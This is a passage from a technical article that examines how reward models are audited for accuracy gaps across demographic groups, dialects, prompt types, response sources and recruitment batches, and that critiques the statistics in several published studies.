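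More comparisons by the same people reduce only the second term. With p = 65% and s = 10 points, the formula gives these results:

| People per group | Comparisons per group | Standard error | Expected disparity among six identical groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 100 | 6.5 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.7 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.8 points | 4.5 points |

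A thousand comparisons by five people give about as precise an estimate as 100 comparisons by 100 people. Treating the thousand as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points, less than a third of the true value.

Pairs derived from ratings also overlap because they share scores. In PRISM, a participant who scored four responses produced six pairs, so one careless score affects three of them.

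A sound audit would therefore report:

- the number of people in each group as well as the number of comparisons
- intervals based on resampling whole people, with correction for the extra noise
- a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels among people thousands of times, keeps each person's comparisons together, and counts how often the shuffled data show a disparity at least as large as the real one
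- the noise-corrected variance between groups alongside the disparity
- every group, attribute and model the auditors tested, since some gaps will look significant by chance.

### Nine reward models on PRISM

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive audit of this kind. They tested nine public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on PRISM. They paired the responses that each participant had rated for a prompt and checked whether the reward model ranked each pair as the participant did. They then calculated disparities for nine attributes taken from the participants' survey answers.

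The researchers had reason to expect differences, because the groups reported wanting different things from a chatbot. Stated preferences varied most with religion, location and ethnicity. For example, Black and African participants tended to give more weight to creativity, diversity and personalisation.

The table combines the audit's disparities with the group sizes. It leaves out the categories that Li and colleagues excluded from their statistical comparisons, such as "prefer not to say".

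| Attribute | Groups | People in the smallest group | Disparity, lowest to highest model (points) | Models with p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 10 | 3 (Sikh) | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 (basic) | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 (Indigenous) | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 9 | 43 (Middle East) | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 (widowed) | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 |
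| Education | 8 | 3 (some primary school) | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 (non-binary) | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 6 | 95 (65 and over) | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 (unemployed, not seeking work) | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models are generally unfair across demographic groups, and that location, ethnicity and religion matter most. They suggest this is because companies recruit labellers mainly in a few regions, but they don't test this explanation. They also note that RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b had quite different disparities (14.9 and 9.9 points for religion, for instance) despite being built on the same language model, which suggests that the training data matter. The disparities show no clear pattern with model size. The largest model had the smallest disparity for age and the largest for religion.

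The religion figures are much less reliable than they look because some groups are very small. The dataset has three Sikh participants, five Hindus, six followers of folk religions and ten Buddhists. The Sikh participants rated 138 responses, which give at most 137 pairs, so one person with unusual tastes could shift that group's rate by many points. The same three people appear in the tests of all nine models, so the large religion gaps found in every model are not nine independent confirmations.

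A rough calculation from the group sizes shows how much chance could explain. Suppose the true agreement rate were 65% in every group.

| | Expected disparity if all comparisons were independent | Expected disparity if individuals' rates had a standard deviation of 10 points | Average over the nine models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 7 points | 12 points | 11.6 points |
| Education | 5 points | 8 points | 4.4 points |
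| Location | 2 points | 4 points | 5.9 points |

Nobody has published the true spread of individual rates for these models, so the 10-point figure is only an illustration. But the gaps between regions exceed both estimates, while the larger gaps between religions could be mostly noise. The best-supported finding is therefore a difference of a few points between regions.

The significance tests are not conclusive because Li and colleagues used Pearson's chi-squared test on the pooled comparisons, which treats one person's choices as independent, even though each participant made about 45 comparisons. If the spread between individuals were 10 points, the test statistic would be about three times too large. Dividing it by three raises the p-value for location in one model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, from about 10⁻¹⁷ to about 0.00008, which is still strong evidence. Only one of the four significant results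 for gender would remain significant.

A small p-value also doesn't show that the disparity reported with it is real. PRISM has 711 non-religious participants and 458 Christians, so a gap of two or three points between them can make the overall test significant even if the 16-point gap between the two most extreme groups is due to chance. A large disparity can also be statistically insignificant. RISE-Judge, another of the nine models, had a religion disparity of 10.1 points with a p-value of 0.22, even though the test exaggerates significance.

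Differences in how people use the rating scale could also affect the results. Participants in Africa gave responses an average score of 71 out of 100, compared with 61 in the Middle East. People who score nearly everything close to the top may leave smaller gaps between responses, and near-ties are hard for any model to predict. The audit's formula counts an exact tie as a preference for the second response in the pair, so agreement on ties is arbitrary.

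### Whose viewpoints score highest

An agreement rate measures how well a reward model predicts a group's choices. Li and colleagues also asked which groups' viewpoints receive the highest scores. They took questions from a collection of 710 controversial topics, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, and prompted language models such as GPT-4o to answer in up to 50 words as a member of each group. A reward model then scored the answers.

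Answers written as if by non-religious people scored −6.33 on average, ahead of those written as if by Christians (−6.94), Muslims (−7.08) and Buddhists (−7.23). Only the differences between scores matter, and under the Bradley–Terry model the 0.90-point gap between non-religious and Buddhist answers gives the non-religious answer a 71% chance of winning a comparison. Answers written as if by people in the United States scored 0.80 points above those from Latin America and the Caribbean, and white answers scored 0.86 above Indigenous ones. Non-binary answers scored 0.45 points below male ones and 0.55 below female ones. The gaps between age groups were at most 0.27 points (p = 0.049).

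GPT-4o wrote the Buddhist answers, so the test measures how a reward model scores GPT-4o's imitation of a Buddhist. A language model told to imagine belonging to a religion may mention the religion where a real believer would simply answer the question. The reward model might then give the answer a lower score for digressing, regardless of the viewpoint expressed. An answer written as a non-religious person is probably closer to a chatbot's default style.

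As a check, Li and colleagues scored real statements about civic issues from government and other institutional sources in seven countries. Mean scores ranged from 0.65 for Australia to 2.24 for Italy, which they take as support for a regional bias. However, Canada had the second-lowest mean, 0.70, whereas Northern America had been near the top in the test with generated answers. Different institutions also write about different topics in different styles. The check therefore shows that scores vary by source, but not that the same regions are at a disadvantage in both tests.

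A related audit, *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025), compared mean rewards for eight demographic groups. In every reward model it tested, the means differed significantly between the groups in at least 23 of the 28 pairs. However, a group's mean may reflect its prompts, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

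Holding the response fixed avoids some of these problems. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the demographic attribute in a prompt and had a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, score the same response under both versions. Scores were systematically higher when the prompt described someone white or male. If every response to a prompt receives the same bonus, the bonus does not change which response wins. More worryingly, the reward model also gave higher scores to responses written for the version of the prompt it was scoring. A training algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt would then train the language model to answer differently depending on the person's race or gender. However, the experiment tests the effect of the people described in prompts, not whether the model's scores match the preferences of annotators from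 those groups.

### Reward models and survey opinions

Public opinion surveys provide real views from much larger groups. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with answers from 60 American demographic groups. Each model scored the possible answers to each question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The resulting distribution can be compared with a group's actual answers.

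The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the percentages along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. With N answers in order,

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1), averaged over the questions.

Suppose a question has three ordered answers. The reward model's distribution is 50%, 30% and 20%, and the group's is 20%, 30% and 50%. Turning one into the other means moving 30% of the total by two steps, a distance of 0.6. The alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

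Alignment with human opinion varied more between reward models than between groups. On a similar test with PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best. On OpinionQA, the seven models mostly agreed on which groups they were closer to, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and close to zero for US citizenship. On PRISM, the correlations were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute.

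Elle found that reward models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. This would surprise anyone who expects reward models to reflect educated, well-paid technology workers.

Part of the pattern may come from the alignment measure. A reward model that scores all four answers to a question equally has a distribution of 25% for each. Its alignment is 1 with a group whose answers are evenly spread and 0.5 with a group whose members all choose the answer at one end of the scale. A reward model with no opinions would therefore seem to favour groups with mixed views over groups with strong shared ones, and several such models would agree on the ranking. This could explain why people at the political extremes ranked poorly.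 A better test would check which answer the model scores highest, or compare groups whose answers are about equally spread.

The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and bare survey answers such as "a somewhat good thing" are unlike the full responses that reward models are trained to score. Elle found that the format of the question didn't affect the ranking of answers, but tested this on only one survey question.

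Elle then tried to move the models towards particular groups by adding one of three kinds of text before the question:

- a short description, such as "I was born as a female"
- an instruction to answer as if belonging to the group
- a survey question about the attribute, followed by the group's answer.

The effect sizes were 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06, respectively, all statistically significant but small. They didn't amount to a dependable improvement, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the added text. In a separate test on stereotypes, the added text made two of five models more likely to prefer stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

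This is reasonable evidence that a developer can't fix an existing reward model just by adding a description of the user to its input. But these models weren't trained to use such descriptions, and a model trained on comparisons that included them might respond differently.

### How much demographic labels explain

One objection to all these audits is that demographic groups are the wrong subgroups. Two people of the same age, gender and religion can want very different things from a chatbot, so we may learn little about either of them from a gap between group averages.

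Recent work gives the objection some support. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that people's labels for English and Spanish tweets depended more on the tweets' content than on the annotators' demographic groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that earlier studies compared models given demographic information with models given only the text, and not with models given the annotator's identity. Some of those studies found that demographic information improved predictions of people's judgements, but part of the apparent benefit might come from recognising individual annotators.

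The most direct evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two years after the original PRISM study, the researchers invited 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, to talk to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second received a text containing either demographic facts about the participant or those facts plus a summary of the person's past preferences. The third was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and the fourth also had a component that learned each individual's preferences.

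Participants preferred both preference-trained models to the ordinary model and to the model with the text. It made little difference whether the text contained only demographics or the richer summary. Adapting to the individual also added little to pooled training.

That result weakens the case for dividing users by demographics, but it also casts some doubt on the view that individual differences are the real issue. If people's tastes differed strongly and the model had learned them, the personalised version should have won clearly. Most participants may want similar things, or a few dozen comparisons per person may be too few to learn how each person's tastes differ. Tastes may also have changed in two years. The study measured average satisfaction, which can hide a small group that pooled training serves badly.

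*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tested whether annotators' traits predicted how inconsistently they rated harmful prompts. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables together explained little or none of the variation. Two groups could still rate equally consistently and prefer opposite things. But the finding helps the audits in one respect, because a reward model would agree less often with a group whose members rated more erratically, even if the model represented their preferences well. The study suggests that this isn't a major problem, at least for judgements of harm.

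Defenders of demographic audits can also reply that a label may explain little variation overall and still mark a serious failure. Suppose a group makes up 2% of annotators, its average agreement rate is 15 points below everyone else's, and individual rates within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The share of variance that the label explains is

0.02 × 0.98 × 15² / (0.02 × 0.98 × 15² + 10²) = 4.4 / 104.4 ≈ 4%.

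Although the figure is only 4%, the reward model is much worse for the average member of this group than for other people. Explained variance gives small groups little weight for the same reason that average accuracy does.

Group differences may also appear only on certain topics. According to *Beyond Demographics*, the effects seem to be strongest when the text concerns the annotator's own identity, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic text. Averaging over prompts about recipes, homework and religion would dilute such an effect. An auditor could analyze the relevant prompts separately, though each split leaves fewer annotators and makes the estimates noisier.

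*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) examined how often people in different groups called two language models equally good, which it counted as a tie. In the United States, the effects of age and politics mostly added up, and interactions between them accounted for only 7% of the variation in tie rates. That share was about 41% for age and ethnicity, and also for politics and ethnicity. This suggests that an audit by one attribute at a time may miss groups such as older Black users. But some combinations had as few as 170 observations. If the true tie rate were 20%, the standard error for a group of that size would be about 3 percentage points, so some of the apparent interaction is probably noise.

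An audit that finds only small disparities between demographic groups is reassuring only about the groups the auditor checked. A reward model may agree equally often with men and women, and with people of every age group and religion, and still fail people who prefer blunt answers.

### When groups write different prompts

A second objection applies even if demographic differences are real and large. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so each group judged responses to different questions. A group's low agreement rate may reflect what its members asked rather than how the model treats their preferences.

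Suppose a reward model agrees with everyone on 70% of factual prompts and 58% of prompts about values. One group writes 80% factual prompts and another writes 30%. Their agreement rates are

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 58% = 67.6%

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 58% = 61.6%.

The disparity is 6 points, as large as most of the location disparities Li and colleagues found, even though the model treats both groups identically on each type of prompt.

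Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as confounding, the causal inference term for a hidden factor that influences both a supposed cause and its effect. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions, which elicit detailed answers full of jargon, and are also more likely to prefer such answers. Someone looking only at the recorded choices could conclude that jargon is good for everybody who asks a medical question. If researchers assigned prompts at random, experts and laypeople would judge the same kinds of answers, and any remaining difference in their choices would come from their preferences.

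They tested how much this matters for training, using the relabelled version of HH-RLHF, which gives each pair a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label. They gave the reward model the annotator's objective and varied how closely it matched the type of prompt. When helpfulness annotators saw only ordinary requests and harmlessness annotators saw only provocations, the reward models did well on those combinations. On the opposite combinations, their accuracy was just below 55%, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mixed cases. A model with a separate output for each objective was also more accurate, especially with extra training that discouraged it from relying on the prompt type.

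The experiment used two artificial objectives rather than real demographic groups, but the same problem can affect an audit. If one group asks only about religion and another only about software, nobody can tell from the data how well the model would predict the first group's choices about software.

In PRISM, the types of conversation that different groups had overlap substantially but unevenly. Participants talked about anything they liked (unguided conversations), about their values or about something controversial. Unguided conversations made up 40% of the data from native English speakers, 58% from people with basic English and 79% from the three people with some primary schooling. Li and colleagues pool all the conversations in the agreement rates they report, without adjusting for these differences.

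The choice of responses is another confounder. After the first turn, both responses came from the model the participant had rated highest, so which model wrote them depended on the participant's taste. Two responses from the same model are probably harder to tell apart than responses from different models, so a group that had longer conversations would tend to have a lower agreement rate.

Auditors can correct for the differences they can measure. They can calculate each group's agreement rate within each prompt type, then average the rates using the same weights for every group. In the example above, equal weights would give both groups 64%, and the disparity would disappear. Using only opening turns would remove the problem with later responses. Neither step corrects for differences within a prompt type, where two conversations about values, for example, may have little in common. Auditors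 can also over-adjust. If a group's religious questions are part of what makes its experience different, removing their influence hides some of what the audit was meant to find.

If a reward model is unreliable on the questions that people in one region tend to ask, those users may not care whether the cause is their prompts or their preferences, because they get worse results either way. The cause matters to a developer, though, because almost anyone might be able to provide more comparisons on difficult prompts, but only members of the group can show what they prefer.

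The clearest way to separate the two is to have every group judge the same responses. A researcher could use Community Alignment's shared prompts to compare the groups' agreement rates on identical pairs, resampling by person, and check which of PRISM's gaps reappear.

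## Audits by prompt type, language, response source and collection batch

Subgroups defined by prompt, dialect or response source are often easier to audit than groups of people, because an auditor can identify many of them from the text alone. Sometimes the auditor can also change one feature, such as the dialect, and keep the rest of the comparison the same, which avoids the confounding that makes PRISM's demographic gaps hard to interpret.

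### Which model wrote the response

Verhoeven and colleagues wanted to know which comparisons a reward model can predict from general rules and which it has to memorise. They trained 25 reward models on random subsets of PRISM, and another 25 on subsets of the English part of Community Alignment. Each comparison appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets. For every comparison, they then calculated

memorisation = (average probability that the 20 models trained on it give to the annotator's choice) − (the same average for the other 5 models).

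Suppose someone preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If the 20 models trained on that choice give it an average probability of 90% and the 5 that weren't give it 30%, memorisation is 60 points. The 20 models have memorised a choice that other people's comparisons don't predict. If both averages are 90%, memorisation is zero. Verhoeven and colleagues always held out all of a person's comparisons together, so a model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one conversation and use them to predict that person's choices in another.

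Next, they fitted a small neural network to predict these averages from features of each comparison, including the annotator's survey answers, the models that wrote the responses, and the responses' length and tone. They then measured how much each kind of feature affected the network's predictions. The features explained 52% of the variation in held-out performance on PRISM and 38% on Community Alignment. These associations don't prove that a feature caused a reward model's errors.

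On PRISM, the most important feature was which models wrote the responses. For held-out comparisons, its average effect was 0.44 on the network's scale, compared with 0.36 for length and complexity and 0.09 for everything known about the annotator. The names of the 21 language models were not in the reward models' input, so the reward models must have relied on differences in style. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 models much as users' ratings did (a rank correlation of at least 0.81). When an annotator preferred a response from an unpopular model, reward models trained on that comparison did moderately worse on it than usual, and those not trained on it did much worse.

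Recognising a popular model's style helps a reward model on a PRISM test set, because the same 21 models wrote the test responses. It helps much less in RLHF, where every response comes from the one language model being trained. Verhoeven and colleagues found that performance also fell on PRISM comparisons where one model wrote both responses. These pairs are probably harder for people too, but they are the closest to how a reward model is used in RLHF. A developer could therefore get a more realistic estimate of the reward model's performance by testing on these pairs alone.

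*CHARM* (2025) found that widely used reward models favour responses from particular language models. A preliminary test found the same bias in generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of producing only a number, though reasoning models seemed less affected. The paper proposes adjusting the training data using the language models' ratings on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. This reduced the bias and improved agreement with human preferences.

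Several smaller subgroups of PRISM showed a similar pattern. The reward models did well on unseen comparisons when the annotator had chosen the longer response or the one that complied with the request, but they had to memorise many of the cases where the annotator preferred the shorter response or a refusal. They also did much worse on unseen comparisons where the annotator preferred a non-English response, although they handled these normally after training on them. Only about 1% of the pairs had one response in English and one in another language, so even a large error on them would barely change the average.

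### A recruitment wave that looks like education

One model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment, so a reward model can't use the writer's identity as a shortcut. In this dataset, annotator traits had the largest effect on held-out comparisons, mainly because of annotators with at most a secondary education. Belonging to this group lowered predicted performance by 0.82 on the network's scale. The next largest effect of any annotator trait was 0.29.

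As mentioned earlier, nearly all of these people joined in a second recruitment wave. The shares of annotators in each combination show how closely the two overlap:

| Education | First wave | Second wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most secondary school | 2% | 13% |
| Some post-secondary | 6% | 1% |
| Post-secondary graduate or higher | 79% | – |

Auditors doing an ordinary demographic audit would probably compare results by education but not by recruitment wave. They would conclude that reward models fail less educated people, and the obvious remedy would be to recruit more of them. The second wave was already an attempt to do that. If something about that wave caused the problem, such as different instructions, a different recruitment agency or less attentive annotators, a third wave run the same way would add more of the same errors.

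Verhoeven and colleagues checked two other explanations and found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics people discussed. To separate the effect of education from that of the wave, one would compare less educated people in the first wave with those in the second, and people with different levels of education within the second wave. The data include about 770 annotators, but only about 15 less educated people in the first wave and about 8 people with some post-secondary education in the second, which is too few for either comparison to be useful.

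Less educated annotators supplied 22% of all comparisons, and because annotators were held out at random, each training set contained about four fifths of this group. The reward models still did badly on the held-out members, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Either people in the group want very different things from each other, or many of their choices were careless or between responses they liked about equally.

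Careless choices would produce high memorisation, because a model can fit a random click only by memorising it. They would also explain why the reward models did worse on this group even after training on its comparisons (an effect of −0.59). If carelessness is the cause, low accuracy doesn't mean that the reward model serves these people badly, because their clicks are a poor record of what they want. Asking some of them to judge the same comparisons again would help to show whether they chose carelessly.

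These results all come from reward models built on Llama-3.2-1B, which has only one billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained them for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy was highest after one pass and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A normal training run would probably show less memorisation. The individual estimates are also noisy because each comparison has only five held-out models.

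They repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model. On PRISM, its results for individual comparisons correlated strongly with those of the one-billion-parameter model, and the same features mattered most. This makes the finding about response source fairly convincing, at least for small models. The published check doesn't cover the recruitment wave, so that result still rests on the smaller model alone.

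### The same comparisons in another dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dialect by translating 1,843 comparisons into African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The comparisons came from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and excluded programming questions. One program applied ten grammatical rules, such as dropping "is" in certain places, and another applied ten rules for spelling words as people pronounce them.

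All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the AAL version than on the other version, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model preferred the response that gave out a number.

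Because the comparisons are the same in both versions, a difference in topics can't explain the drop. But the translations may not resemble what AAL speakers write. Speakers who checked the spelling rules rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning and only 3.01 for sounding natural. Some of the drop may therefore be a response to unnatural text in general. A useful control would make the same number of changes to spelling and grammar without imitating any dialect.

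The reward models also scored responses in standard American English 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations higher than the same responses in AAL. They scored standard English higher even when the prompt was in AAL. Results were mixed when Mire and colleagues compared 2,365 AAL texts written by people, mostly tweets, with human translations into standard English. Six reward models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. This check is imperfect because the texts had no prompts and don't look like chatbot responses, but it casts doubt on the idea that reward models generally score AAL lower.

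It's also unclear whether a preference for standard English in replies is a failure. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that wrote in AAL less desirable than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret, since a PIN is just as private in either dialect. But those figures come from translating both the prompts and the responses, and most chatbots reply in standard English, so translating only the prompts would better show how much AAL speakers lose in practice.

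### Groups that ask different questions

Groups often ask about different things, which a translated test can't capture. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, the audit that compared mean rewards for eight groups, tries to address this by giving each group its own prompts. The groups are academic fields, from physics to quantitative finance. The researchers collected 2,000 papers for each field. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's real abstract. Eight reward models scored these responses.

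The argument is that experts wrote all the abstracts, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average. This assumes the abstracts are equally good by the standards a reward model should apply. Mathematics abstracts are often only a few sentences long, and reward models tend to favour longer text. A lower average for mathematics could reflect this length bias, a real difference in how well the abstracts answer the prompt, or a difference in how the model treats the subject.

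The audit also claims that the best reward models are the fairest. It measures unfairness as the largest gap between two fields' average scores, divided by the overall mean score. This measure is unreliable because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding ten to every score changes no ranking but shrinks the gap to 9% of the mean. The published values range from 10% to 263% in size, and one is negative because that model's mean score is below zero.

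The F-statistic, which compares the variation between fields with the variation within them, doesn't have this problem. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B was still the most even of the eight models, with an F-statistic of 70. But Nemotron-4-340B, which had the best overall performance and a gap of only 12%, had the second-highest F-statistic, at 428. The evidence that better reward models are fairer is therefore weak.

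The audit shows that several reward models favour the same subjects. Five of the other seven models had a correlation of at least 0.82 with Nemotron across fields, while two had negative correlations. A more informative test would give each model a good abstract and a flawed one on the same topic, and check whether the model ranks them correctly as often in economics as in physics.

### Prompts that call for different styles

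*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust when a good response for one prompt is a bad one for another. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses to the same basic task, written by language models in clearly different styles. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that only this response suits. In one item about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition goes with a short formal answer, and a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers goes with a long casual one.

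In this design, a reward model that ignored the prompt would get 50% of the comparisons right and pick the best of the four responses for one prompt in four. Suppose it always ranked the responses A > B > C > D. When comparing the best response with the other three, it would be right all three times on the prompt where A is best, twice where B is best, once where C is best and never where D is best, for a total of 6 out of 12.

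The best conventional reward model of the 24 systems tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 70.0% of pairs right and picked the best response 49.2% of the time. A model that judged 40% of the pairs perfectly and ignored the prompt on the rest would also average 70%. Language models trained with DPO and used as reward models did only slightly better than the 50% expected from ignoring the prompt. One such model from the Tulu 3 family got 55.4% of pairs right, compared with 62.7% for a separate reward model with the same backbone.

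Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing what it asked for. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, was about as accurate when asked to rank the responses, but it gave the same order in only 16% of cases.

Language models wrote the responses and most of the prompts, and other language models checked them. The researchers inspected only a random fifth by hand, so some of the missing 30 points may come from items without a clear right answer. The users are also unusually explicit about what they want. Reward models might do even worse with real users, who often leave their preferences unstated, but some of those errors would come from missing information.

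### Why reward models neglect the prompt

The training data may be responsible. In many comparisons, the better response is clear without reading the prompt, for example because the other one is garbled or rude. According to *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such comparisons encourage the reward model to ignore the prompt. It then loses accuracy on the subgroup of comparisons where the prompt decides which response is better. Adding more comparisons that can be judged without the prompt would make this worse.

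Their remedy adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for taking the prompt into account. In outline, training minimises

Bradley–Terry loss − λ · I(prompt; score | response),

where I is the conditional mutual information and λ sets how much the extra term counts. The mutual information measures how much the score of a fixed response depends on the prompt. If "Yes." gets the same score whatever the question, and the same is true of every other response, this term is zero.

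Liu and colleagues report that, with this remedy, their reward models were more accurate and more consistent than strong alternatives, on data both similar to and different from the training data. They also report that RLHF with these reward models produced better-aligned language models. This is good evidence that prompt neglect is partly a training problem and that developers can reduce it without new annotators.

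A reward model that depends more on the prompt isn't always better, though. The one that gave higher scores when a prompt described someone white or male also depended on the prompt. A developer who uses this method should therefore check, as RMGAP does, that the model ranks responses better, and not only that its scores vary more with the prompt.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits a reward score into two parts, one that depends only on the response and one that depends on both the prompt and the response. An audit could group together the comparisons in which the two parts favour different responses, because those are where ignoring the prompt is most likely to cause an error.

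### Scores by category

The most common subgroup audit is accuracy by category, which reward model benchmarks usually report. The RMGAP results show how much variation an average can hide. The table shows how often each system picked the best of four responses, as a percentage.

| System | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average | Weakest category, points below average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
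| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 49.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | 50.0 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 43.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grading one response at a time | 25.6 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 25.5 | 20.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 32.4 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 1.6 |

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the weakest category is 7 points below the average and 14 points below the best category. The weakest category isn't the same for every system. Reasoning was hardest for conventional reward models, and writing was hardest for language models that graded responses. Zhou and Li suggest that long texts distract the graders, and that mathematical solutions leave too little room for differences in style. A small gap isn't necessarily good news either, because the DPO model has the smallest one in the table and is close to guessing in every category. (The third system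 is below 25%, probably because it often gives several responses the same grade, which counts as a failure.)

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models prefer responses that meet a particular user's needs, which general benchmarks leave out. Its 2,830 comparisons are based on questions from real users who had described what they needed. Both responses in each comparison are of good general quality, but one addresses the user's needs and the other avoids them. Human raters scored the responses that addressed those needs about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting them, and the others about 1.5.

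The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 72.4% right on art and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. Accuracy varied more for some other systems, such as the reward model internlm2-7b-reward, which ranged from 66.0% to 75.0% across the same topics. None of the systems saw the user's history in the main test, because Ma and colleagues found that simply adding it made standard reward models less accurate.

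These scores may be inflated. The responses that ignored the user's needs also got slightly lower ratings for general quality, such as 4.30 against 4.97 for helpfulness on society and culture, so a reward model could often pick the right response without using any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the responses, which may have given it an advantage in judging them.

### What fixed categories miss

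A category can cover less than its name suggests. The "safety" prompts in RMGAP are harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Zhou and Li removed standard refusals from the responses. This makes sense for a test of style, but a score of 53.4% in that category doesn't measure whether the reward model prefers a refusal when someone asks for help with a crime.

Categories can also hide a weakness that cuts across all of them. *LongRM* (2025) found that reward models became significantly less accurate as the context grew longer, whether or not their weights were public. Suppose a reward model is right on 72% of short conversations and 50% of long ones, and a tenth of the conversations in each category are long. Its accuracy is then

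0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 50% = 69.8%

in every category. The scores look perfectly even, although the model is guessing on long conversations. Some studies exclude such cases from the start. Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, dropped all comparisons longer than 1,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so their results don't cover long conversations at all.

The same applies to dialect, response source and recruitment wave, none of which corresponds to a topic. RewardBench has a further problem with response source. Mire and colleagues explain that some of its labels come from people, but others simply treat a stronger model's response as better than a weaker model's. A reward model that gives higher scores to the stronger model's style would do well on those comparisons even if it ignored the content of the responses.

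Developers can check many of these subgroups without new annotations, for example by sorting an existing test set by length or by which model wrote each response. They can also reserve responses from some language models, and data from some recruitment batches, for testing only. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out response models and groups of users because otherwise a reward model can use the same shortcuts in training and testing. For each of these checks, someone still has to think of the relevant feature first.

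## Methods that search preference data for hidden subgroups

Search methods look through the comparisons for subgroups that nobody has named, while an audit covers only those the auditor thinks to check. For classifiers, slice discovery and GEORGE find such subgroups by grouping inputs that a model handles badly. Methods for preference data look for patterns in how people disagree. Saravanan and colleagues proved that stable disagreement can't be distinguished from guessing using anonymous forced choices alone, so each method has to add an assumption or use extra information.

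### A spread of scores instead of one

An ordinary reward model may give the same score to a response that everyone finds fairly good and to one that half the annotators love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the response's score is a random draw from the normal distribution with those values. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers a to b is the chance that the draw for a is higher. When a wins the comparison,

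loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

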